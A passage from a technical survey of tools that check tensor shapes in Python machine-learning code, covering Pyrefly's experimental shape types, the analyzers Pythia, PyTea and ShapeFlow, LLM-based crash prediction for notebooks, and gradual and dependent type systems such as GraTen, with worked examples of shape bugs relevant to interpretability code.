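Pyrefly is Meta's type checker for Python, and Meta runs it on the code of Instagram and PyTorch. Its shape support, which is still experimental, extends Python's types with arithmetic on axis sizes and a small language for describing what each operator does to a shape.

An axis size can be a number, a symbol or an expression, as in `Tensor[[B, T, 3 * D]]`. `Int[D]` is the type of an integer in the program whose value is D, such as the width in a model's configuration. If x has the type `Tensor[[B, T, D]]`, then `x.size(2)` has the type `Int[D]`, and dividing it by a number of type `Int[H]` gives `Int[D // H]`, where `//` is division rounded down. An earlier attempt in Pyre, Meta's previous checker, needed a special type for each kind of arithmetic. For example, `Tensor[float, M, Literal[2], IntDiv[M, 2]]` becomes `Tensor[[M, 2, M // 2]]` in Pyrefly's notation.

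A checker with such expressions has to decide when two of them are equal. According to Pyrefly's *Talk*, a transcript of a presentation at PyCon US 2026, the designer decided early on not to use a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of equations. Pyrefly instead simplifies both expressions and checks whether the results are identical. It never asks whether some X satisfies 13 = X + 6. Pyrefly's *Shape Types* lists some of the rules:

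| Expression | Simplified form |
|---|---|
| `2 * C // 2` | `C` |
| `(H - 1) * 2 + 2` | `H * 2` |
| `(a * b) // b` | `a` |
| `N * (X // N)` | no change |

The last expression equals X only if X is a multiple of N. With N = 12 and X = 770, for example, it gives 768.

Simplification can fail to show that two equal expressions are equal, which leads to a false alarm. Navigara's *Avik Chaudhuri* (2026), a collection of code changes by a Meta engineer who works on the shape support, includes a typical case. Pyrefly expanded B × (2A − 1) to 2AB − B, so it could not cancel the factor when the program divided by 2A − 1. Chaudhuri added a step that looks for common factors before dividing. The designer says in the talk that the procedure works well in practice but is not guaranteed to settle every case.

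### Rules for operators

Some operators need only an ordinary type signature. Matrix multiplication, for example, takes tensors of shape (M, K) and (K, N) and returns one of shape (M, N). For the others, Pyrefly's developers write a short function in a restricted subset of Python that calculates the output shape from the input shape without processing any data. They took the idea from PyTorch's compiler, which has a "fake" version of each operator for the same purpose.

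The rule for `expand_dims`, which NumPy's developers couldn't write in general, works like this for an input of shape (3, 4) and axis −1:

1. The output has one more axis than the input, so it has 3.
2. Axis −1 counts from the end, so the rule adds 3 and gets position 2.
3. The rule puts a 1 at position 2 and copies the other sizes in order, which gives (3, 4, 1).

Axis 3 would be out of bounds, so the rule would report an error. The rule for reductions is about as short and either drops an axis or sets its size to 1.

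These rules are in stub packages, files that describe a library's types to a checker without modifying the library. Contributors can therefore add rules for an operator without changing Pyrefly.

### From annotated boundary to inferred shapes

Pyrefly's main example is nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's small teaching version of GPT-2. Karpathy wrote the shapes in comments next to the code. With Pyrefly, the programmer annotates shapes at the boundaries of each class and function, and the editor displays the shapes in between.

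For the attention block, the constructor declares the model's width as `Int[D]` and its number of heads as `Int[H]`. The method that runs the block takes a `Tensor[[B, T, D]]` and returns a `Tensor[[B, T, D]]`. D and H belong to the class, so they stay fixed once the program has created the block, while the batch size B and the text length T can change with every call. Pyrefly infers the rest. The last column shows the sizes for GPT-2 small with 8 prompts of 10 tokens:

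| Step | Inferred shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute queries, keys and values together | (B, T, 3 * D) | (8, 10, 2304) |
| Split them into three tensors | (B, T, D) each | (8, 10, 768) |
| Divide the features among the heads | (B, T, H, D // H) | (8, 10, 12, 64) |
| Swap the position and head axes | (B, H, T, D // H) | (8, 12, 10, 64) |
| Multiply queries by keys | (B, H, T, T) | (8, 12, 10, 10) |
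| Multiply the attention pattern by the values | (B, H, T, D // H) | (8, 12, 10, 64) |
| Swap the axes back and join the heads | (B, T, D) | (8, 10, 768) |

The result matches the declared return type, so the block passes. The last step passes because Karpathy's code gives the tensor the same three sizes as the input, which Pyrefly already tracks. If the code had multiplied the number of heads by the size of a head, the last axis would be `H * (D // H)`, which Pyrefly can't simplify to D. The programmer would have to suppress the error with a `type: ignore` comment.

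### Where checking stops

When Pyrefly can't work out a shape, it falls back on `Any`, Python's type for a value that could be anything. A checker accepts every operation on such a value. If one size comes from a plain `int` with no symbol attached, Pyrefly treats only that size as unknown and keeps the number of axes and the other sizes. It loses the whole shape if a program builds its layers in a loop and passes the list to PyTorch's `nn.Sequential`. The output is then a plain `Tensor`, and Pyrefly doesn't check shapes in later steps until the next annotation.

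That next annotation restores the shape, but Pyrefly accepts it without checking that it is correct. This affects interpretability code, which mostly starts from recorded activations. Pyrefly has no shape package for TransformerLens, so a tensor from that library's activation cache would probably arrive without a shape, and the researcher would have to declare it. If they declared the order as batch, head, position, feature when it is really batch, position, head, feature, Pyrefly would check the rest of the program against the wrong order. jaxtyping would catch the mistake at runtime if the sizes conflicted with those of another tensor.

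Pyrefly's own files can also cause gaps. Pyrefly's *Contributing to Tensor Shape Support* warns that an operator whose shape rule contains an unsupported construct gives an unknown shape wherever a program uses it, with no error message there. The developers test for such rules by checking the stub files directly, but they skip this test for the PyTorch package for now because some of its older rules aren't valid Python.

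A new user can easily run Pyrefly without checking any shapes. The shape packages have to be installed separately, and without a configuration file Pyrefly runs in a basic mode that doesn't show shape errors. To see them, the user has to change the mode to `default` or `strict`, or create `pyrefly.toml`. Pyrefly's recommended first test is a file that multiplies a (2, 3) matrix by a (3, 4) matrix and asserts that the result has shape (2, 4). If the assertion passes, the installation works. In real code, `reveal_type(x)` prints the shape that Pyrefly has inferred for `x`, or shows that it hasn't inferred one.

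### Ported models and agents

The team had annotated at least 28 models by the end of April 2026, according to Chaudhuri's code changes. These include BERT, Llama, a Mixtral-style model, image classifiers and speech models. One batch of nine needed 11 `type: ignore` comments in total, five of them for algebra that Pyrefly couldn't simplify.

This is good evidence that the method can handle neural networks, but weaker evidence that it can handle interpretability and evaluation code, which more often looks up values in caches, selects entries and averages. Analysis scripts also often change from one experiment to the next, whereas a model runs the same few operations in a fixed order.

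Lists of layers with different shapes are one of two recurring causes of lost shapes that the designer names in the talk. In many image networks, each stage doubles the number of channels, so successive stages take C, 2C and 4C channels. Python can't express that an element's type depends on its position in a list. The usual workaround is to declare the list with `Any` and annotate each layer when it is retrieved. Transformers mostly avoid the problem because every layer has the same input and output shape, so Pyrefly can follow a loop over the layers.

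The other cause is that Pyrefly lacks facts about divisibility. A programmer can't declare that the width D is a multiple of the number of heads H, so Pyrefly can't use that fact in its algebra. The designer thinks Pyrefly could support such declarations, but that they would require more work wherever a program introduces a symbol.

The designer annotated nanoGPT by hand and used AI agents for most of the other models. The agents were often too pessimistic at first and had to be told to try things that they assumed a type checker couldn't do. Pyrefly now comes with written instructions for agents. An earlier version of these estimated that a first pass gets 80–90% of the way, and that most models need two or three rounds. It also had the agent restructure code to make shapes easier to follow. The current version, Pyrefly's *Agent Skill for Tensor Shape Porting*, tells the agent to leave the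 program's behavior alone and proceed in five phases:

1. Confirm that Pyrefly, PyTorch and the shape packages work in the project's environment.
2. Collect evidence about the shapes from comments, assertions, layer sizes and tests.
3. Find out which operations Pyrefly has rules for.
4. Annotate one module at a time.
5. Run the checker and report every place where the shape is still unknown.

The second phase matters most for finding old mistakes. An agent that works only from the code will tend to describe what the code does. If a function accidentally transposes its table, the agent could declare the result as head by layer, and Pyrefly would accept it. A comment or test that gives the intended order can expose the conflict. The workflow's metrics, such as the share of assertions with full shapes, don't measure whether the annotations match the intended shapes, so a researcher should still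 read the annotations at each function's boundaries.

### NumPy, JAX and jaxtyping annotations

At the time of PyCon US 2026, Pyrefly's shape checking worked only for PyTorch. By late 2026, Pyrefly also offered packages for NumPy and JAX, and one for using PyTorch with einops, a library for rearranging axes.

Navigara's *Steven Troxler* (2026), a collection of another Meta engineer's code changes, dates the first JAX package to August 25. Troxler wanted to give JAX's developers something concrete to react to, and deliberately kept the package small. It covered creating arrays, arithmetic with broadcasting, matrix multiplication, reshaping, transposing and reductions. Where the rule language couldn't yet express an operation, Troxler left the shape unknown. For example, the checker didn't check `matmul` on batches of matrices, because they are common in JAX and rejecting them would be worse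 than ignoring them. It would also have accepted reshaping a (4, 6) array to (5, 5), which changes the number of entries from 24 to 25 and so fails when the program runs. Each test file runs against the real library as well as through the checker, since a stub can be self-consistent and still describe JAX incorrectly.

Pyrefly's developers still call the feature experimental. They aim to keep behavior mostly stable for people who only use the packages, and expect more changes for those who write shape rules.

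Projects that already have jaxtyping annotations can opt in with the decorator `@static_jaxtyping`. Pyrefly then translates `Float[Tensor, "batch channel"]` into its own types. The first version of this, from March 2026, differed from jaxtyping in a few ways:

- It ignored the number type, so it didn't distinguish `Float` from `Bool`.
- It dropped the `#` marker, which allows an axis to have size 1, and treated the axis as an ordinary one. A correct call that relies on the marker could therefore cause a false alarm.
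- It reported an error if one function mixed the two notations.

jaxtyping's notation also can't share a symbol among the methods of a class, so nobody can carry the fully checked nanoGPT over to it. Its advantage is that the same annotation works before the run and during it. At the time of the talk, Pyrefly's own notation had no runtime checker. For short analysis functions, which rarely need shared symbols, jaxtyping's notation therefore seems the better choice.

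### Swapped tables, wrong averages and columns

For incompatible sizes, Pyrefly mainly saves time, because it gives the error before the program runs.

Swapped axes are where symbols help most. Here is the faulty `normalize` function from the discussion of jaxtyping, in Pyrefly's notation:

```python
def normalize[L: IntVar, H: IntVar](
    effects: Tensor[[L, H]],
) -> Tensor[[L, H]]:
    return (effects / effects.abs().max()).transpose(0, 1)
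```

The first line introduces L and H as symbols for sizes. The transposed result has shape (H, L), which doesn't match the declared shape because L and H are different symbols. Pyrefly reports the mismatch even if the researcher only uses GPT-2 small, where both sizes are 12.

The sizes have to stay symbolic, though, for Pyrefly to catch the transpose. Suppose a script creates the table with `torch.zeros(12, 12)`, transposes it and passes it to a correct version of `normalize`. Pyrefly infers the shape (12, 12) before and after the transpose, sets both L and H to 12 and accepts the call. The check therefore protects functions with declared symbols but not loose lines in a notebook, where much exploratory research happens.

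An attention pattern has the same problem even inside the model, because its inferred shape is (B, H, T, T) and swapping the last two axes leaves that shape unchanged. A researcher can avoid this by writing analysis functions that take a `Tensor[[B, H, Q, K]]`, with separate symbols for the query and key positions. Transposing the pattern inside such a function gives (B, H, K, Q), which conflicts with any annotation that expects the original order.

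Pyrefly can also catch a reduction over the wrong axis when the axes have equal sizes. In the earlier example of problems and attempts, a function that takes a table of shape (P, A) should return one value per problem, with shape (P,). If it takes the maximum over problems by mistake, the reduction rule gives (A,), and Pyrefly reports an error whether there are two attempts or three. Like jaxtyping, Pyrefly misses the mistake if the function returns only the final average.

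Like jaxtyping, Pyrefly doesn't catch wrong values that have the right shape. For example, it would accept a reshape in place of the axis swap in the attention block, even though the reshape would give the heads values from the wrong tokens.

Unintended broadcasting depends on the annotations. Pyrefly gives no warning about the intended broadcast in nanoGPT, and the mean squared error that came out as 12/9 for a perfect model uses a legal broadcast too:

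```python
def mean_squared_error[N: IntVar](
    predictions: Tensor[[N]],
    targets: Tensor[[N, 1]],
) -> float:
    errors = predictions - targets
    return (errors ** 2).mean().item()
```

The subtraction gives a table of shape (N, N). Nothing in the function conflicts with that shape, and the average turns the table into a single number, so the function should pass. If the display of inferred shapes is on, the editor would show (N, N) next to `errors`, but the programmer would still have to notice it.

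One more annotation is enough to turn the mistake into an error:

```python
errors: Tensor[[N]] = predictions - targets
```

Declaring both arguments as `Tensor[[N]]` also works, because Pyrefly then rejects any call that passes a column. It can do this only if it has tracked the tensor's shape in the caller, so a column from an untracked list of layers would still pass the check.

Pyrefly's developers generally prefer to infer more shapes from fewer annotations, even if that means fewer error messages. Chaudhuri made one such choice in April 2026 for tensors declared with any number of leading batch axes. Pyrefly used to report an error when a function combined two of these tensors and their batch axes had different names. In practice those axes are often identical, so Pyrefly now treats the batch axes of the result as unknown. This avoids false alarms in correct programs, but Pyrefly also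 misses real mismatches between the batch axes.

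## Pythia and PyTea: analyzers for code without annotations

jaxtyping checks nothing in a program without annotations, and Pyrefly checks little. Most research code has none, so several groups have tried to find shape errors in ordinary programs. Those programs reveal many sizes anyway. A line that creates a layer with 784 inputs and 120 outputs fixes two sizes, and a reshape fixes more. An analyzer can start from these numbers, work out the shape after each operation, and look for a step where two sizes conflict.

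However, the analyzer has no information about what the programmer intended. The faulty `normalize` function returns its table transposed, which conflicts with its annotation, but without the annotation it would simply be a function that transposes a table.

### Following shapes through function calls

*Static Analysis of Shape in TensorFlow Programs* (Lagouvardos, Dolby and colleagues, 2020) describes Pythia, an analyzer for programs that use version 1 of Google's TensorFlow library. Pythia builds on Ariadne, which Dolby, Shinnar and colleagues (2018) developed partly because they worried about silent errors in scientific code.

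One of Pythia's test programs processes images of 28 by 28 pixels. It has a helper function for convolution, which slides a small filter over the image, and another for pooling, which here halves the height and width. The program calls each of them twice. With N images, the shapes are:

| Step | Resulting shape |
|---|---|
| Reshape the input into images | (N, 28, 28, 1) |
| First convolution, 5 by 5 filter | (N, 24, 24, 32) |
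| First pooling | (N, 12, 12, 32) |
| Second convolution, 5 by 5 filter | (N, 8, 8, 64) |
| Second pooling | (N, 4, 4, 64) |

The next line reshapes the result into rows of 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 numbers, but each image now has only 4 × 4 × 64 = 1,024. The programmer probably expected the convolutions to preserve the height and width, so that halving 28 twice would give 7.

Pythia finds this mistake by analyzing the helper functions separately for each call. If it merged the two calls, it would have to consider both image sizes in both places and would raise more false alarms. It also records each possible shape as a unit. If a program reshapes its data to (N, 28, 28, 1) or (N, 14, 14, 4), depending on a condition, an analyzer that recorded the possible sizes of each axis separately would get eight combinations, six of which can never occur.

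### Warnings about legal code

The reshape to rows of 3,136 numbers doesn't always crash. For example, 49 images contain 50,176 numbers, which fill exactly 16 rows, but each row mixes numbers from several images. Pythia therefore reports a warning and reserves errors for operations that are certain to fail.

Pythia multiplies the fixed sizes on each side of the reshape, leaving out the batch axis, and warns if the products differ. Here they are 1,024 and 3,136. This rule can cause false alarms because programs often merge axes on purpose. For example, transformer code may reshape activations from (N, 10, 64) to rows of 64 so that each token gets its own row. The products are then 640 and 64, so Pythia would warn about correct code.

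Pythia also warns when a program looks for the position of the largest value along an axis of size 1, where the answer is always 0, and when broadcasting stretches an axis of size 1. The broadcasting warning catches the mean squared error that came out as 12/9 for a perfect model. Lagouvardos and colleagues use nearly the same example, in which a tensor of shape (3,) is subtracted from one of shape (3, 1). Unlike Pyrefly, Pythia needs no annotation to catch this bug.

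The same rule gives mixed results on other examples from earlier:

| Operation | Mistake? | Pythia's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions (3,) minus targets (3, 1) | Yes | Warning |
| Activations (8, 10, 12, 64) minus their mean over positions (8, 1, 12, 64) | No | Warning |
| Token vectors (B, T, N) plus position vectors (T, N) | No | No warning |
| Table of 64 prompts by 64 features minus the 64 prompt averages | Yes | No warning |

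The last two cases pass because broadcasting only adds a missing axis on the left, which Pythia treats as normal. Subtracting a mean is routine in interpretability code, so the second case could give a researcher many false alarms.

### Fourteen bugs from Stack Overflow

Lagouvardos and colleagues used bugs that another research group had collected from Stack Overflow for their evaluation. Fourteen of these were shape bugs, and each came with a fixed version, which made 28 programs.

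Pythia found 11 of the 14 bugs, reporting seven as errors and four as warnings. It also raised two false alarms, both warnings about the same harmless reshape, which appeared in the buggy and the fixed version of one program. Its precision was therefore 84.62%. Two of the missed bugs involved data from a file, whose size isn't specified in the source code, and the third involved library calls that Pythia didn't model. The analysis took 0.26 seconds per program on average. Ariadne found none of the bugs.

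These are good results for a tool that needs no annotations, but the programs were short, and people tend to ask for help when a program crashes, so the sample probably favors bugs that crash. Lagouvardos and colleagues left out 75 bugs from larger GitHub projects because those used too many other libraries. Of the 14 bugs, only the broadcasting mistake and the search along an axis of size 1 clearly ran without an error. Two more were reshapes that crash only at some batch sizes. Pythia caught all four, perhaps partly because its developers wrote the warnings with such bugs in mind. Four cases are too few to estimate a detection rate for silent errors.

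### A constraint for each operation

PyTea does a similar job for PyTorch. Jhoo, Park and colleagues (2021), in *A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors in Deep Neural Network*, describe how it works:

1. PyTea translates the program into a simpler language with 34 basic tensor operations.
2. It follows every path through the program. At an `if` statement whose outcome it can't determine, the path splits in two.
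3. For each operation on a path, it records the constraint that the shapes must satisfy. Multiplying an (a, b) matrix by a (c, d) matrix requires b = c, and a reshape requires the same number of entries before and after.
4. It settles the constraints it can with simple arithmetic and passes the rest to a solver called Z3.

Here is a faulty two-layer network from the paper, with a batch of B images of 784 pixels each:

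| Operation | Constraint | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, multiply by a (784, 120) matrix | 784 = 784 | (B, 120) |
| Set negative values to zero | None | (B, 120) |
| Layer 2, multiply by an (80, 10) matrix | 120 = 80 | None |

The constraint 120 = 80 is false whatever B is, so PyTea can report the error without using Z3. If the programmer changes 80 to 120, every constraint holds and the output has shape (B, 10).

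PyTea needs the Z3 solver when a size depends on something outside the code. Suppose a program loads an image, shrinks it to 28 by 28 pixels, and reshapes it into 784 numbers. The resized image has shape (c, 28, 28), where c is the number of color channels. PyTea assumes that c is between 1 (grayscale) and 4 (color with transparency). The reshape requires 784c = 784, so Z3 looks for an allowed value of c that breaks this equation. It can find c = 3, an ordinary color image, so PyTea reports an error. If the program first converts the image to grayscale, c can only be 1, and PyTea accepts the path.

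PyTea can also mark a path as unreachable if the conditions for reaching it contradict each other, or answer "don't know" if Z3 takes too long. According to PyTea's documentation, Z3 can take too long on non-linear formulas, such as those that multiply unknown sizes.

### Too many paths

The number of paths can grow quickly. Jhoo and colleagues give the example of a network with 24 blocks, each of which randomly applies a layer or skips it, for a total of 2^24, or about 16.8 million, paths. PyTea merges two branches if they return the same shape, their constraints don't depend on the branch condition, and neither changes anything outside the branch. In this network each block returns the same shape either way, so one path is enough. If merging doesn't reduce the number of paths enough, PyTea relies on a time limit.

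PyTea also requires the user to supply the exact command-line settings. It assumes that the program has no recursion, that every loop except those over the data runs a fixed number of times, and that string operations don't affect any shapes. For a loop over the data, it checks only two cases, a full batch and a smaller final batch.

A smaller last batch is a common source of crashes. Suppose a program reshapes every batch to 64 rows, but the last batch has only 32 images of 784 pixels. The reshape succeeds and produces 64 rows of 392 numbers. The program then crashes at a layer that requires 784 numbers per row, after processing all the other batches.

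### PyTea on real projects

Jhoo and colleagues tested PyTea on the 11 official PyTorch example projects. It analyzed six without changes and three after the researchers bypassed complicated data preparation. It failed on the other two, which depend heavily on libraries it doesn't support. Each successful analysis took between 1.57 and 2.40 seconds.

The researchers inserted the same error into nine projects, reducing the first axis of the targets by one just before the loss calculation. PyTea found it in all nine, which shows that it can follow shapes through a whole training program, but this tests only one kind of error. PyTea also found all six shape mismatches that the researchers had collected from Stack Overflow. Its most convincing find was a real mistake in one of the official examples, which would have made the example crash on a grayscale image.

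The researchers saw no false alarms in these experiments. However, according to its documentation, PyTea will raise false alarms on code that uses functions it doesn't support. A script that gets its activations from TransformerLens would probably trigger many.

PyTea can also miss errors when a shape depends on the values in a tensor. If a program uses a mask to select the real tokens from a padded batch, the length of the result is the number of ones in the mask. For texts of four and two tokens, that length is 6. PyTea doesn't track the values in the mask, so it can't check a later reshape that depends on that length. Jhoo and colleagues don't describe a broadcasting warning like Pythia's, so PyTea would presumably accept the 12/9 error.

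### Possible failures and certain failures

PyTea reports the image program because it would fail on some images. For someone who loads only grayscale images, that is a false alarm. *Tensors Fitting Perfectly* (Paszke and Saeta, 2021) describes a tool for the Swift programming language that takes the opposite approach, reporting an error only if it can prove that no sizes would work.

| Code | Report any possible failure | Report only certain failures |
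|---|---|---|
| Layer with 120 outputs, then a layer with 80 inputs | Error | Error |
| Image with 1 to 4 channels, reshaped to 784 numbers | Error | No error |
| The same image, converted to grayscale first | No error | No error |

An analyzer that reports every possible failure can prove a program free of shape errors, as long as it covers all paths and describes every operation correctly. PyTea's developers don't claim this for their tool, which they call a bug-finder. Programmers who use such a strict analyzer have to deal with reports about cases that may never arise. For example, a function that multiplies two matrices of unknown size could fail for some sizes, so a strict analyzer would reject it until the programmer stated which sizes must match. Paszke and Saeta's tool accepts the function and reports an error only when it finds a call that can't work. If the program passes the function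 matrices of shapes (20, 10) and (30, 10), the tool reports that 10 = 30 is impossible.

When this tool reports no errors, the program might work for some sizes but could still fail on the actual data. The tool also misses errors in loops, because it checks the first and last iterations without tracking how shapes change in between. If each iteration halves an axis, the tool can't determine the final size, so it can't check that size against others.

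Paszke and Saeta think this is a good trade for research, where people run most programs once and then change or discard them. That seems right for exploratory interpretability work, since researchers will soon ignore a tool that keeps flagging correct code. Shared evaluation code, which many people run on different data, would benefit more from the stricter approach. Paszke and Saeta give no detection rates, so we can't tell how many errors their approach misses in practice.

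The tool can also fill in sizes. If a programmer writes a blank for the number of inputs to a layer, and the previous step produces 8 × 8 × 5 values per image, the tool fills in 320.

Neither approach can catch unintended broadcasting by checking constraints alone, because a legal broadcast satisfies all of them. Pythia catches some cases only because its developers decided to warn about code that works but looks suspicious.

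### Sizes from the running program

Another way to deal with unknown sizes is to run part of the program. *ShapeFlow* (Verma and Su, 2020) replaces TensorFlow with an imitation whose operations calculate only shapes. In one example, a program trains a network and then crashes because the programmer swapped the images and labels in the evaluation. TensorFlow took 43 seconds to reach the crash, and ShapeFlow took 4.2.

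On 52 programs, ShapeFlow missed one error and raised no false alarms. It was 24 times faster on average than running the program on part of its data, and 499 times faster than using the full data set. But it checks only the path the program takes on that run, and it looks for the same incompatibilities that TensorFlow would. It also gives the average of a whole tensor the same shape whatever the input, so the result would not reveal the 3 by 3 table behind the 12/9 error.

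Notebooks divide a program into cells, which people run one at a time. Variables stay in memory between cells, so the programmer has often already done the run needed to find their shapes. Wang's *Static Bug Detection for ML Programs* proposes a semi-static method that gives the analyzer these shapes before the next cell runs. In Wang's example, one cell loads a table from a file and the next declares that the table has 3 rows. The source code doesn't specify the table's size, but the copy in memory has shape (2, 3), meaning 2 rows, so the analyzer can report the conflict.

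Wang tested the method on Pythia's 28 programs. The extra information exposed a bug in one of the supposedly fixed programs, so the test set had 15 buggy and 13 correct programs.

| Analyzer | Bugs found (of 15) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, code only | 11 | 2 |
| Pythia, with sizes from memory | 13 | 3 |
| GPT-4, code only | 9 | 3 |
| GPT-4, with sizes from memory | 12 | 3 |

Pythia's precision fell slightly, from 84.62% to 81.25%. The GPT-4 figures pool its answers, but by majority vote GPT-4 found only 6 bugs without the sizes and 8 with them. The improvement makes sense because two of Pythia's original misses involved data from files, but it amounts to two or three programs.

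In a larger test, *CRANE-LLM* (Wang, Hernández López and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a notebook's code and a summary of the variables in memory, then asked them whether the next cell would crash and why. The test used 111 notebooks that crash and a fixed version of each. The summary raised GPT-5's accuracy from 68.9% to 76.6%. In one notebook, a model trained on 58 columns received test data with 53, a mismatch GPT-5 could detect only from the summary.

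The false alarms would be a bigger problem in daily use than in this test, where half of the notebooks crash. When GPT-5 only had to predict whether a cell would crash, its scores imply that it caught 88 of the 111 crashes and raised false alarms on 20 of the 111 fixed notebooks. If one cell in 20 crashed, the same rates would give about 40 correct warnings and 171 false ones per 1,000 cells, so fewer than one in five warnings would be right. Newer models would presumably do better. The only bugs in the test set are crashes, so the results don't show whether a model with the same information would detect an unintended (3, 3) table.

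### Maintenance and later work

None of the four older tools looks like a practical choice for a safety laboratory today. Pythia works only with TensorFlow 1, and its developers wrote that supporting version 2 would require reworking the analysis. ShapeFlow also follows the version 1 style of program. Paszke and Saeta's tool belonged to Swift for TensorFlow, which TensorFlow archived in February 2021. PyTea does support PyTorch, but its installation instructions still point to version 0.1.0.

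In *Dimspector*, which presents a more recent prototype from Brown University, Rousell and Muna-McQuay observe that the vast majority of people don't use such tools. They replaced PyTea's solver with a simpler comparison of formulas, and they ask programmers to annotate each function's inputs. With those annotations, Dimspector catches a function that adds a position bias of shape (seq_k, seq_q) to attention scores whose last two axes are (seq_q, seq_k), even if the two lengths are equal. But it can't yet handle classes or dictionaries, which rules out most PyTorch models. *Dynamic Inference of Likely Symbolic Tensor Shapes in Python Machine Learning Programs* presents ShapeIt, a tool that tries to save programmers from writing annotations by inferring symbolic ones from a run of the program. A person still has to compare the inferred annotations with the intended shapes, as with those that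 AI agents write for Pyrefly.

The editor tool shapels also flags impossible matrix multiplications before the program runs, and it needs no annotations. The researchers who ran the notebook experiments have moved on to repairing crashes, Varro writes in *Runtime-guided LLM-based crash identification and repair for ML notebooks*, which describes a project that ran until September 2026.

The work most relevant to silent errors has moved beyond shapes. *Data aware Static Analysis Improving Semantic Fault Detection in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes an analyzer that tracks how a program has processed its data and checks this against rules about the input each library function should receive. It could warn, for example, that a program is training a scale-sensitive model on unscaled data. If a researcher wrote the rules, it might also catch a missing padding mask or an unsubtracted mean. So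 far its developers have tried it on a sample of real notebooks, where it found faults that an analysis without information about the data would miss.

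## Type systems with proven guarantees about shapes

A program can still crash on a shape mismatch when Pythia or PyTea reports no errors. Several groups have designed type systems for tensor code and proved what passing the type checker guarantees. Most of the proofs concern crashes, and they hold only under certain assumptions.

### Sizes inside types

In most programming languages, a type can contain other types, as in a list of integers, but it can't contain values. A dependent type can. If `Mat p q` is the type of matrices with p rows and q columns, matrix multiplication has this type:

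```
for all p, q, r:  Mat p q → Mat q r → Mat p r
```

The function takes a p by q matrix and a q by r matrix and returns a p by r matrix, for any p, q and r. If a program multiplies a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 3 matrix, the checker sets p = 4, q = 5 and r = 3, and gives the result the type `Mat 4 3`. If the second matrix is 6 by 3, q would have to be both 5 and 6, so the checker rejects the program.

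The same check works with symbolic dimensions. The `normalize` function, which scales a table of layers by heads, should have the type "for all L, H: `Mat L H → Mat L H`". The faulty version returns the table transposed, as a `Mat H L`. The checker would need a proof that L equals H for all L and H to accept this. That equality doesn't hold in general, so the checker rejects the function, as Pyrefly does.

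Other operations need arithmetic. Stacking a matrix with p rows on top of one with q rows gives p + q rows:

```
for all p, q, r:  Mat p r → Mat q r → Mat (p + q) r
```

In the earlier example, a program stacks matrices B, C and B, then multiplies A by the result. If B has m rows and C has k, the stack has (m + k) + m rows, but a programmer would probably declare A with k + 2m columns. The checker has to establish that these two expressions are always equal. *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* shows the example in the style of Idris, a language with dependent types, where the programmer proves the equality by hand and tells the checker where to use it. A small change to the program can require a new proof. Pyrefly avoids the manual proof by simplifying both expressions and comparing them.

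Reshaping is harder to check because it must preserve the number of entries, which is the product of the axis sizes. When the sizes are unknown, the checker has to reason about products of unknowns. If the number of axes is also unknown, it has to reason about lists of unknown length too. Hattori, Kobayashi and Sato (2022) note in *Gradual Tensor Shape Checking* that shape inference is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can get it right for every program.

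### GraTen: assertions where inference fails

Hattori and colleagues built GraTen, a tool that infers tensor shapes where it can and leaves the rest to runtime checks. It works on OCaml programs that use PyTorch through the OCaml-Torch library. Its refinement types combine an ordinary type with a condition, as in "a tensor whose shape is [10]".

Suppose a model applies a function f to a vector and then applies a function g to the result. The function f returns a vector whose length is the input's length divided by a setting s, and g accepts only vectors of length 10. Without any annotations, GraTen infers that the input's length divided by s must be 10, so it rejects a call with s = 1 and a vector of length 20.

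If the model skips f when s is 1, the condition on the input is still the same, because dividing by 1 changes nothing, but GraTen doesn't infer it. After the `if` statement, GraTen infers only that the result is a tensor of some shape. It accepts the program but inserts an assertion before g, which stops the program unless the shape is [10]. If the programmer annotates the intermediate result's length as the input's length divided by s, GraTen infers the original condition again and drops the assertion.

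Hattori and colleagues proved that a program GraTen accepts, when run with its assertions, can only return a value, run forever or stop at a failed assertion. It can't pass a library function a tensor the function can't handle. They also proved a gradual guarantee, which means that making annotations less precise never causes GraTen to reject a program it would otherwise accept and doesn't change the result of a program that already ran successfully.

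These proofs assume that the library functions' declared types, which Hattori and colleagues wrote by hand, are correct. If one declaration wrongly stated that transposing a matrix preserves its shape, the guarantee would not hold. The theorem also allows an assertion to fail after hours of computation, so its practical value depends on how many assertions remain.

The researchers tried GraTen on 26 example programs from OCaml-Torch, the longest with 258 lines. They first rewrote parts that GraTen didn't support, such as lists of layers. Ten programs needed neither annotations nor assertions, and seven more lost all their assertions once the researchers added annotations. The other nine kept at least one assertion, in some cases because the program loads a tensor from a file and the tensor's shape isn't in the code. An interpretability script that loads saved activations would have the same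 problem.

The number of annotations varied a lot between programs. In one image-generation program, two annotations removed 38 of 40 assertions, mainly because GraTen had inferred an imprecise type for a helper function with 24 callers. A translation program still had 3 of its 11 assertions after 34 annotations. Every analysis took less than five seconds.

GraTen is weaker than ordinary dependent types on swapped axes. Hattori and colleagues discuss a function that transposes a matrix but is annotated as returning a matrix of the input's shape. GraTen accepts the function because the annotation would be true for a square matrix, and inserts an assertion that compares the two shapes. In the faulty `normalize` function, this assertion would pass for GPT-2 small, just as jaxtyping's check does. Hattori and colleagues suggest letting programmers mark annotations that GraTen must prove before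 the run.

### Gradual shape types for PyTorch

Migeed, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Shape Analysis with Gradual Types*, developed a gradual type system for PyTorch. In their notation, an axis size is either a number or `Dyn`, which means unknown. For example, `(Dyn, 3, Dyn, Dyn)` describes any number of color images of any height and width. The whole shape can also be `Dyn`. They call a more precisely annotated version of a program a migration if it still passes the type checker, and they ask three questions about a program:

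1. Is there a migration with a number in place of every unknown size?
2. Is there a migration that meets extra conditions, such as a batch size between 5 and 20?
3. Does an `if` statement that depends on shapes always take the same branch?

One of their examples applies two convolution layers to the same images. One layer requires 2 channels and the other 4, so the program crashes on every input. If the input has the type `(Dyn, Dyn, Dyn, Dyn)`, a gradual type checker accepts the program, because it compares the unknown number of channels with 2 and with 4 separately, and an unknown size is compatible with both.

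To find the mistake, the tool turns the type rules into constraints and passes them to Z3, the solver that PyTea also uses. Here the number of channels must be compatible with both 2 and 4, and the only solution is to leave it as `Dyn`. If the user requires it to be a number, there is no solution. After removing the layer that needs 2 channels, a user could ask for a height of 5 to 20, a width of 2 to 10 and a batch size of 5 to 20. The tool might then return (19, 4, 19, 9).

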